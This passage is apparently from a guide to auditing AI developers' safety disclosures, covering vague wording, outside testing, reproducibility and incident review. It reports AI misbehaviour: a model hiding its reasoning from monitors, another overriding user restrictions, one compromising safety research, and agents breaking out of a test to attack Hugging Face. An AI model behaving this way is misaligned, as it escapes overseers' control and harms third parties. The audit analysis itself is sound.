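European Union law is less clear. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), the Act doesn't clearly state that it covers internal models, although several of its provisions could be read that way. Kwon and Casper argue that it would cover most internal models once a company builds them into a working system. Even so, the company must give the AI Office a detailed Model Report only when it places a model on the market. That report must describe how the company has used the model, including in developing other models. Until then,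 the AI Office mainly has the company's general framework and any serious incident reports.

### Why developers report less about internal use

Charnock and colleagues set out several reasons a developer might have for staying quiet. Publishing how much of its computing power goes to internal models could reveal its research strategy. Competitors who saw a sudden increase might speed up their own AI research and make a dangerous race worse. A detailed account of internal safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model get around them. Companies also worry about their reputations, and a duty to publish could discourage them from looking hard for problems.

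Security is a strong reason to withhold the design of a monitoring system but a weak reason to withhold the date when staff began using a model. The concern about racing is harder to dismiss, because secrecy might then serve the public as well as the company, but it applies mainly to figures on computing power. Charnock and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive figures confidentially with regulators or outside evaluators and giving the public a general summary. They admit that this can't remove the risk to a company's reputation, since the figures may still alarm a regulator.

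Companies have already published some of this information. Anthropic disclosed that it had set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before making Mythos Preview widely available to staff, which partly answers the question about prior assessment. In 2025 it argued in a pilot report that the sabotage risk from internal and external use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR (2025) reviewed that report after seeing redacted and unredacted drafts.

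Charnock and colleagues recommend four disclosures that they think would be especially useful and cost companies little:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them;
- broadly, how the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models;
- which safeguards apply to internal use;
- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

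The last is the easiest to report badly. If Corvane says that its engineers review 90% of the changes Tarn 2 makes to its training code, a reader still needs to know whether they test each change or just glance at a summary. The other 10% could include the most important changes.

A company can put this information in the system card or in a separate regular report. A card is more convenient, but it may cover only the internal work that helped to produce the released model. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. An auditor should look in both places and note whether an outside body has checked the company's claims, because outsiders cannot otherwise test a model that only the company's staff can use. Such checks can also help the company. A METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring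 and security, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about.

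## Vague wording and what it can hide

A company can also describe its oversight in words too vague to check. If Corvane writes only that its engineers "carefully oversee" the changes Tarn 2 makes to its training code, no later evidence could prove the claim wrong.

### Rewriting a statement as a claim

To find out how much a company has really said, a reader can rewrite each safety statement as a claim with four parts:

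- the *subject*: which version of the model, in which product, with which safeguards on;
- the *quantity*: what the company measured, and the result;
- the *comparison*: an earlier model, a human expert or a limit set in advance;
- the *condition*: the circumstances in which the claim holds, such as how hard the testers tried.

Any detail the company doesn't supply stays blank in the rewritten claim. Suppose Corvane writes that Tarn 2 is "highly resistant to misuse". Corvane has given only the model's name, so the rewritten claim has seven blanks: "Tarn 2, in (which product?), refused (how many?) of (how many?) dangerous requests, against (how many?) for (which other model?), when testers had (how long?) and used (which methods?)."

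Promises have the same four parts, with slightly different meanings. The subject is whoever has to act, the quantity is what they will do, the comparison is the standard for having done enough, and the condition is whatever obliges them to start. If Corvane promises to "strengthen safeguards as appropriate", it leaves out every part except the subject, which is presumably Corvane.

The next step is to look for the missing parts in the developer's other disclosures. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) does this for eight release documents, tracing each claim back to its evidence. Google DeepMind's short card for Gemini 3 Pro states that the model reached none of the company's critical capability levels. To understand that claim, a reader needs a separate report, where the company defines the levels and describes its assessment.

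For each remaining blank, the reader should ask whether any plausible answer would change their view of the risk. It matters a great deal if Corvane's testers had only an hour, but it probably doesn't matter which software they used to record their results.

### Six statements from 2025 and 2026

The first two statements below come from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. The third is from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version), and the fourth is from the web page that introduces it, *Frontier Safety*. The last two are from 2025 frameworks by Anthropic and xAI, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026).

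| Statement | Source | What the company supplies | Main blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than its predecessors." | OpenAI | Subject and comparison | How much more robust, and how often it still fails |
| "received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as Sol" | OpenAI | Subject, comparison, a ratio and the kind of task | How many flags Sol received |
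| "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" | Google DeepMind | Condition: no safeguards in place | Heightened from what level, and how much harm is severe |
| "Where required or appropriate, involve external parties to help inform and guide the approach." | Google DeepMind | A kind of action | Who decides, who the outsiders are and what they see |
| "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" | Anthropic, in Stelling and colleagues | Subject and aim | How many days, and what level is acceptable |
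| "implemented appropriate information security standards" | xAI, in Stelling and colleagues | Subject | Which standards, against which attackers |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* fills part of the first blank. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's own refusals therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, an improvement large enough to make "significantly" a fair word. These figures cover only hacking, so a reader would still need to search the system card for other subjects.

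The second statement is more precise because OpenAI says it simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But it doesn't include the number of flags Sol received, so readers can't work out Astra's total, which is half of Sol's. If Sol was flagged on 2% of the tasks, the totals would be about 1,080 for Sol and 540 for Astra. At 0.02%, they would be about 11 and 5, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The first place to look for the totals is the fuller account of the simulation, which OpenAI links to.

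A monitor flags only the misbehaviour it notices, and OpenAI discloses in the same overview that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. Fewer flags could therefore mean that Astra misbehaves less, that its misbehaviour is harder to notice, or both. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, which supports the first explanation, but a reader would still want to know how often the monitor misses bad behaviour by each model.

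Google DeepMind's wording gives a general definition of a threshold, and the company also sets levels for particular risks. The Anthropic and xAI statements come from policies, so a reader could look for the missing detail in the companies' system cards. Anthropic has since replaced the policy quoted here.

### Patterns to look for

Many of the blanks in the table come from adjectives that the company hasn't tied to a measurement. "Robust", "appropriate" and "severe" are reasonable summaries if the reader can find the number behind them. Companies can be more exact. As Stelling and colleagues note, one of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improving AI is an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3, made in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. People might disagree about whether a new model was that large an advance, but they would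 be judging it against the same standard.

Developers also often compare a model only with the one before it. Five of the seven points in OpenAI's overview of Astra depend on a comparison with Sol. This helps customers who already use Sol decide whether to switch, but it doesn't establish that Astra is safe enough, especially as thezvi had found in OpenAI's own results that Sol tended to override users' restrictions. A more capable model can also do more damage each time it fails, so half as many failures may not mean half the risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison about itself, saying that it has more essential information than earlier cards did. This tells readers little if they don't know what the earlier cards left out.

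Precise comparisons can mislead too. Chan's July 2024 article *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* pointed out that Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with the scores of the original GPT-4, although OpenAI had since released better versions. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on a test of general knowledge when prompted to reason step by step, and compared this with the scores of other models that had not been prompted the same way. GPT-4o scored 87.2% when the same method was used for all of them.

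Generic disclaimers are harder to fault because they are almost always true. "May generate harmful content" applies to practically any language model, so it doesn't help a reader choose between models or decide which safeguards to add. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) criticises cards that rely on such warnings without describing the tests, the failures or the conditions in which safety gets worse. Corvane could replace the disclaimer with a finding that a business customer could act on, such as "Tarn 2 refused 97% of direct requests for malware, but only 60% when the user presented the request as part of a story."

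Companies often make promises instead of reporting results where the research is unfinished. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often commit to "developing" safeguards without specifying them. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to models at its highest misalignment level. That was probably true, but readers can't tell from it whether any approach works. They also can't check whether a company kept a promise unless the promise is tied to a date or an event. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results with its releases, so Stelling and colleagues could point out that it had released Grok 4 without a model card.

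Averages can hide the worst case. If testers tried ten jailbreak methods on Tarn 2, with 100 requests each, and it refused 99% of requests under nine of the methods and 24% under the tenth, its average would be 91.5%, the figure OpenAI reported for Astra. An attacker would use the tenth method. OpenAI has classifiers and account monitoring behind the model's refusals, and nothing suggests that Astra's results were this uneven, but an average alone can't rule that out. A developer can solve this by reporting the lowest refusal rate for any one method alongside the average.

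OpenAI did something similar in its 2024 card for GPT-4o, where the overall risk rating was the highest rating in any category. Persuasion was rated "medium" and the other categories were lower, so the overall rating was "medium". Even so, Samadi warns that readers may remember such a label and forget the test and threshold behind it.

Splitting a result into parts can also hide an effect. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon, and divided the work into five stages. According to Chan, OpenAI treated the stages as five unrelated tests, applied the stricter standard of statistical significance this called for, and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task, and that adding their results together showed a significant benefit for people who already had expertise.

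### How common vague wording is

The best evidence on company policies comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A commitment worded "we may consider" scored lower than one worded "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks, two others reviewed the scores, and the team published its reasons for all 780.

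Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part of the gap came from standards that at least one company could meet.

The low scores reflect gaps in substance as well as vague wording. A company also lost points for having no internal auditors or no executive in charge of risk, so the scores don't show that 82% of a typical framework is vague. The scores for individual criteria are more relevant. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on stating their capability thresholds in numbers. No company scored above 10% on setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

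Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, and they scored companies only on what they had written, not on how they behaved. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this, and readers can check the published reasons for G42's scores.

They could also watch wording change, because Google DeepMind revised its framework while they were working.

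| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Revising the argument that a model is safe | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Who oversees decisions | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |

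Google DeepMind (2025) said in its September 2025 announcement of version 3.0 that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions to identify the threats needing the strictest governance. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the definitions had become less precise. Both could be right if the company narrowed its focus while making the thresholds harder to measure. But in the first row, Google DeepMind removed the number and the comparison years, so outsiders have less to check. Its internal rules may not have changed. A published list of changes, with reasons, would help settle this. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, it published extensive reasons that readers could at least argue with.

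Chae and colleagues studied the model cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. These were open-weight models, so the original developer often can't fix a problem in the copies people have downloaded. Of the 500 models, 498 had a card, 376 (75.2%) had fields specifically about safety, and only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy. Keywords about information security appeared in 288 cards, keywords about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in 256, and keywords about bias in 183.

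A keyword count can't distinguish a detailed test from a passing mention, so these figures probably overstate how much useful information the cards contain. Chae and colleagues write that safety sections "frequently" rely on high-level disclaimers, but they give no figure. They provide better evidence that popularity doesn't lead to fuller documentation. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of the keywords a card contained, while cards from the same developer tended to resemble each other. Millions of downloads are therefore no reason to assume that someone has checked a model's card.

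### What would show "safety washing"

Leon Staufer, the AI Agent Index's lead author, made a stronger accusation in the University of Cambridge's announcement of the results. He said that developers published broad safety and ethics frameworks that "sound reassuring" but gave limited evidence about the risks, while disclosing much more about what their agents could do. He said this imbalance "suggests a weaker form of safety washing". The term is modelled on "greenwashing", in which a company makes itself look kinder to the environment than it is.

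Most developers in the Index disclosed no internal safety results for their agents, which supports the claim of imbalance. But the imbalance also has innocent explanations. Capability benchmarks are often ready-made, while a company may have to design a safety test for its own agent. It may also believe that the maker of the underlying model has tested enough.

To show safety washing, a critic would first need evidence that the wording misleads people. Researchers could give one group of business customers Corvane's framework and launch post, give another group the same documents plus all the test results, and ask both how likely Tarn 2 is to leak a customer's data. If the first group thought a leak much less likely, Corvane's wording would be misleading, whether or not anyone at the company intended it.

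Selective publication would be better evidence of intent. Suppose Corvane ran ten safety tests, Tarn 2 beat Tarn 1 on four of them, and Corvane published exactly those four. If it had picked four tests at random, the chance of picking those would be 1 in 210. Corvane might have had another reason, such as the other six tests being the most sensitive, but it would need to explain its choice. Outsiders would usually need a whistleblower or a regulator to tell them about the unpublished tests.

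The Index's evidence supports little beyond Staufer's hedged wording. Chan, writing about capability claims, also cautioned that exaggeration isn't necessarily deliberate, because even the companies find it hard to know how well models perform. And some companies publish results that anyone engaged in safety washing would surely have left out, such as OpenAI's disclosure that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

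### Silence and half-truths in law

U.S. securities law distinguishes silence from misleading statements, and an auditor can use the same distinction. The Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) concerned Macquarie, whose subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of around 3%. In 2016, a United Nations agency adopted a rule that would cap the sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public documents. In February 2018, it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its share price fell by 41%.

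An investor, Moab, sued under a rule that forbids false statements and forbids leaving out facts needed to keep "statements made" from misleading. The Court unanimously held that a pure omission doesn't violate this rule, even if another regulation required the company to disclose the information. But a company can violate the rule with a half-truth, which the Court described as a statement that gives the truth "only so far as it goes" and leaves out critical qualifying information.

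If Corvane's system card doesn't mention political persuasion, that is a pure omission. It is a half-truth if Corvane writes that Tarn 2 refused 98% of dangerous chemistry requests while knowing that a widely shared jailbreak reduces this to 20%. The half-truth is worse for readers, because they may look elsewhere if they find nothing about a risk, but will probably stop looking if they read "98%".

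Under the text of California's SB 53 in AGORA, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about how it implements or complies with its own framework. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure*.

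An important similarity with *Macquarie* is that both rules apply only to misleading statements, so a company that says nothing about a risk is unlikely to break either rule by silence alone. It could still break a separate duty to disclose. The Securities and Exchange Commission can act against a company that omits information the agency's regulations require, and a large developer violates another part of SB 53 if its transparency report omits the required summary of its risk assessments.

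The comparison is weak in other respects. *Macquarie* interprets a federal securities rule, so it doesn't decide how a California court must read SB 53. Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split* notes that the Court also declined to say when a half-truth is misleading, which is the question an auditor would most like answered. A fall in a share price gives a court some evidence of what mattered to investors, but nothing similar shows which facts about catastrophic risk are material. SB 53's first ban also covers only catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so Corvane's 98% figure would count only if it concerned weapons capable of harm on that scale. A misleading statement about bias would normally fall outside the ban.

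The ban is also difficult to enforce. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Somebody has to find out that the 98% figure was misleading before the ban can have any effect. If Corvane had written only that Tarn 2 "robustly" refuses dangerous requests, the statement would be much harder to prove false.

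### Why developers write vaguely

That last problem gives companies a reason to be imprecise. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the law's ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Large developers have to summarise their assessments, so they can't avoid the subject completely, but they can choose softer words in those summaries and say less in interviews and blog posts.

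The fear of lawsuits is a better excuse for vague promises than for vague results. A company that promises to fix every serious flaw within ten days may face a flaw that takes twenty, and California can then fine it for breaking its own framework. Reporting "61% correct" carries little risk if that was the score, and the good-faith exception should protect an honest and reasonable mistake. The $1 million fine is also modest, at less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, which is above $500 million. But a company that makes many statements could face several fines, and the damage to its reputation might cost more.

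Developers are often right that an exact number would give a false impression of knowledge, but they can still be specific about what they don't know. Samadi praises OpenAI's card for o1, in which the company clearly warned that its tests gave only a lower limit on the model's potential risk and that the released version might perform differently from the near-final one it had tested. Anthropic was similarly clear when it admitted that it couldn't rule out dangerous abilities in Claude Opus 4.

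Flexibility has some value for policies too. Stelling and colleagues accept that a framework can help a company learn how to manage risks nobody has managed before, and that phrases like "as appropriate" may suit that purpose. Such phrases are less suitable when a law holds the company to its framework. Corvane could keep its flexibility and still be accountable by writing that it will normally act within ten days and will publish its reasons whenever it doesn't.

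The complaint that openness attracts criticism is fair. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* opens by saying that the model is "capable of hiding its reasoning from internal monitors". OpenAI had disclosed this itself, adding that the findings came largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. The article's opening line leaves out that condition, so the rewriting method is as useful on a critic's sentence as on a company's.

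An auditor who counts vague sentences will find most of them in documents from the companies that publish the most. Stelling and colleagues name six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that promised a safety framework at the Seoul summit in 2024 and hadn't published one, so they had no framework in which to find vague sentences. An auditor should therefore record missing documents before comparing wording, and then compare the share of each company's claims that are complete instead of counting the vague ones. The 12-framework study gave companies points for each specific commitment, and Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest.

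## Checking the disclosure against outside tests and incidents

Corvane's documents could name every risk on an auditor's list, report a test for each and word every claim precisely, yet still leave out the most important fact about Tarn 2. If Corvane's testers missed a serious problem, or found one and kept quiet, the system card would read much like a safe model's. The auditor therefore needs evidence that Corvane doesn't control: tests by outsiders, attempts to repeat the company's results, and incidents after release.

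### Who ran the tests

Developers run most of the tests in their own system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 outside evaluations, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards. They get most of their funding from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

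The 68% figure gives every test equal weight, so a set of 50 questions counts as much as a three-week investigation. The study could also trace funding only where evaluators and funders disclosed it, so developers may pay for more outside testing than it found. When a developer has paid for a test, an auditor has reason to find out whether the evaluator could have published unfavorable results. Payment alone doesn't make a result wrong, since companies also pay the accountants who check their books.

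If a card reports no outside test, the company usually hasn't broken a promise. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's safety framework 25% on having outsiders replicate its evaluations. OpenAI committed to working with third parties only if it decided that a release warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that few developers across the field take part in outside evaluation, all of them voluntarily, and that evaluators mostly test what a model can do and rarely examine the company's security or governance.

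### What to record about an outside test

Suppose Corvane writes that "Ostrey, an independent firm, found no serious weaknesses in Tarn 2's safeguards against hacking." Ostrey is also invented. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) provides a template that an auditor can use to judge how far to trust this claim. The template was drawn from 25 earlier papers and refined through interviews with ten experts. Under it, evaluators should explain their choices, assumptions and limitations, and report six features of the test.

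| Feature | What to record | What Corvane's card gives |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The testers' expertise and background | The firm's name |
| What | The version and parts tested, and what would make the result out of date | "A near-final version" |
| How | The method, and what the result means | "Attempts to bypass filters" |
| Access and resources | Whether safeguards were on, and how much time and computing power the testers had | Nothing |
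| Integrity | Who chose the testers, who paid them and what the contract allowed | "Independent" |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how outsiders can ask for corrections | Nothing |

Real reports have similar gaps. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, from 0 to 2 on each feature. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Only seven reports gave any information about access. Only three gave any about integrity, and they mostly described arrangements for the people whose scores served as a human comparison. No report said what change to the model would make its results obsolete. Like STREAM, the scores measure only the reporting, and reports may have improved since.

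Time matters because a short test can easily miss a real weakness. Suppose skilled testers find a way past Tarn 2's filters about once in every 40 hours of work. Ostrey would then have a 61% chance of finding nothing in 20 hours, but a chance of under 1% in 200 hours. If it found nothing, Corvane could truthfully write the same sentence about either test.

The right to publish matters just as much. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that an evaluator's findings may reach the public as a detailed report, a summary or a bare statement that the review took place, or not at all. It recommends that the evaluator keep editorial control and that the developer have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. If Ostrey needs Corvane's permission to publish, a reader can learn little from Ostrey's lack of published criticism.

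An auditor should also check who judged how serious a finding was. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw its model Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in the test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic itself rated the finding "low severity", so an auditor should look for the partner's account and see whether the partner agrees.

### What missing settings do to a score

To repeat a test, an outsider needs to know how the developer set it up. This includes basic settings such as the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's word choices are. For tests of AI agents, the outsider also needs to know how the agent planned its work and what limits it had.

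Test settings, such as the limit on answer length, can change a score a great deal. Suppose Tarn 2 solves 80% of a set of problems when its answers can be as long as it needs, but 30% of the problems need longer answers than the test allows. If those problems are no harder than the others and every unfinished answer counts as wrong, the score falls to 56%. A reader who sees only the 56% might think the model is much less capable than it is.

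Publications usually leave out some of the settings needed to repeat a test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one of these settings. In 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both tested the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none. These figures may overstate how much is left out, because some of the missing details may be in appendices that the database didn't capture.

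Few benchmark results can be compared with a second tester's, but when they can, the scores often differ. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. Not all of these differences are meaningful, because the 5% threshold doesn't allow for chance. On a test with 40 questions, getting two more right raises the score by 5 points.

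The project's website, EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, now covers about 135,000 combinations and gives lower figures. Of these combinations, 78% lack at least one setting, and 21% of comparisons between parties diverge. The change doesn't show that developers have become more open, because the collection has grown and the 78% counts only settings that apply to the test in question.

It helps an auditor to list the settings that the card omits for each important score. If an outsider later gets a different result, the auditor can check whether those settings explain it before anyone accuses the developer of exaggerating.

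### Trying to measure Claude Fable 5

Outside testers faced a harder version of this problem in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's filters checked each prompt for questions about hacking, biology and chemistry, or building AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Developers who used the model through its programming interface got a refusal instead, unless they chose to send the prompt on to Opus.

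Testers therefore had to decide whose answers to measure. Vals AI, a testing company, published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93.18%, the second best of any model, when Opus answered the questions it refused. It scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The first score measures what a customer gets if Opus fills in, and the second what a customer gets from Fable alone, but neither measures how much science Fable knows.

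The overall ranking hardly changed. Fable scored 75.14% on Vals AI's general index when Opus answered the questions Fable refused, and 74.92% without Opus. An auditor who looked only at that index would have missed the large effect of refusals in the subjects most relevant to misuse.

ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its tests because Anthropic kept all prompts for 30 days and the foundation didn't want to hand over its private questions. Benchmark companies couldn't test Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it to the public, so the evidence on that model came from Anthropic and from evaluators it had given access to.

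### Simula's analysis of the card

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the security centre of the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers wanted to know how far an outsider could check what the developers had written. They didn't test the models.

They found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some of these headline scores depended on:

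- Anthropic's internal testing software;
- evaluation methods that Anthropic keeps private;
- large computing budgets;
- settings that the public programming interface doesn't offer.

Simula's summary lists these causes without naming the benchmarks. The full report, *The Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 System card: A Detailed Analysis*, is on Simula's *CAISS reports* page.

The causes don't all have the same remedy. Anthropic could publish its testing software, or at least describe it. That wouldn't help outsiders who can't afford the computing power, but a developer could also publish a score from a cheaper run that others can repeat. When Simula published its article, nobody outside Anthropic could have repeated any of the tests, because the company had shut down both models for all users after a U.S. government order.

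Published settings can be wrong, so an auditor should check for a changelog before reporting that a result doesn't replicate. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models shows that two days after release, the company corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business test, from "max" to "high". It also replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on figures in three sections. Anyone who had tried to reproduce those results from the first version would have started from the wrong setting or the wrong model.

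Simula also criticised how the card presented some safety results. The card reported UK AI Security Institute tests that found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards also blocked fewer prompt-injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, and handling of self-harm risks had got worse. Simula called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed, because the card placed these results under a reassuring headline without drawing attention to them.

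The criticism of emphasis is fair, but a reader of the whole card would find these results, so they aren't omissions. "Seven times" also means little without the starting rate, and OpenAI's comparison of flags for Astra and Sol has the same problem.

Two of Simula's other findings do concern missing information. Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about training data contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test material and can inflate its scores. It had also added a background measure that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. A hidden measure like this makes published scores especially hard to reproduce, because an outsider who gets a low score can't tell whether the published score was too high or the measure was active.

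Simula found limits on reproducibility in OpenAI's and Google's cards similar to those in Anthropic's, and comparable safety declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave more information than either company about contamination and about how its models compared with competitors'. An auditor who read only the criticism of Anthropic might wrongly conclude that its card was the worst of the three.

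### How much reproducibility to expect

Four Oxford researchers argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. Researchers can usually rerun an ordinary image-recognition test because they have the code and the data. But when a developer reports that outside testers found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons, researchers typically get a few sentences, without the test procedure or the reasons for the threshold. The paper's reproducibility ratings are the four researchers' own broad judgements, but they fit the gaps in the biological reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

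Vishwarupe and colleagues don't want companies to publish dangerous material. They propose that scientists who can't release their test materials show them to a confidential panel or, if that is also impossible, make a weaker claim. NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, would apply these rules to the papers it accepts, so they wouldn't bind a company that publishes only a system card.

Suppose Corvane says its weapons test is too sensitive for anyone outside the company to see. It can report that it ran the test and found the result reassuring, but an auditor shouldn't treat that report as proof that Tarn 2 is below a danger threshold. Some tests are easier to share than companies assume. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic ran one evaluation on a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents so that the results would be reproducible.

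### The Hugging Face incident

An incident can reveal behaviour that no published test covered. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. In its August report on the incident, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test was scored.

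Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. An auditor should therefore search for reports by victims, customers and regulators as well as by the developer.

The next step is to compare the findings with what was already public. Because the models were internal and system cards normally describe released models, the most relevant earlier documents are about related models or the company's general practices.

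| Document | What it said | How it compares with the incident |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 | Its results showed that the model Sol tended to override users' restrictions | A similar tendency in a related model |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Agents at four companies, including OpenAI, routinely overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks | A close match in behaviour and apparent motive |
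| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | It covers internal models getting around oversight "in some cases" | A reader couldn't tell whether this case was included |
| OpenAI's July post on long-running models | An internal model spent about an hour getting around limits on outside access | Very similar behaviour, but with much less serious consequences |

OpenAI had disclosed its models' tendency to get around restrictions and published examples, although the July post came out in the same month as the attack and described events from weeks earlier. None of the passages in the table describes hundreds of agents acting together against another company. The clearest gap is therefore that readers knew one agent might break a rule but had little information about what many agents might do together.

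The outside investigation also had limits. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material to review that they had to give a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Under these conditions, motive is harder to establish than the fact that agents broke in, so an auditor should give a finding about motive less weight.

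### Guarding against hindsight

After an incident, readers can easily find a sentence in the release documents that now looks like an obvious warning. Suppose Tarn 2's card describes 30 kinds of worrying behaviour, and one of them later causes serious harm. Critics will quote the description of that behaviour and ask why Corvane ignored it. They are unlikely to mention the other 29, which looked just as worrying at the time and led to nothing.

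An auditor can reduce this bias by working from copies saved before the incident. The auditor can also ask a colleague who hasn't heard about the incident to read those copies and list the problems they would expect. Such a colleague may be hard to find for an incident as famous as the attack on Hugging Face. The next best method is to compare the card with others from the same period. If every developer described similar behaviour in similar words, this developer's wording gave readers no special reason to expect trouble.

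The auditor should also distinguish between what the company knew, what it could have found, and what nobody could reasonably have expected. If Corvane had seen the behaviour in tests and left it out of the card, it withheld information that readers needed. If it never tested several agents together, the gap is in what it tested, and the criticism is stronger if its customers were already using the model that way. A company can't disclose a behaviour it had no way of knowing about.

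An incident doesn't by itself prove that a risk estimate was wrong. If ten companies each face a 3% chance of a serious breakout in a year, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one has a breakout is about 26%. A company that has one may still have estimated its risk correctly. The details of the incident can still be evidence against the estimate, for example if the agents used a route that the company's documents had described as closed.

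Reported incidents are also a skewed sample of what goes wrong. People notice when an AI agent breaks into a company, but may never notice that a model slightly favours one group of job applicants. So a year without reported incidents after release is much better evidence against the first problem than against the second.

### What mandatory audits will add

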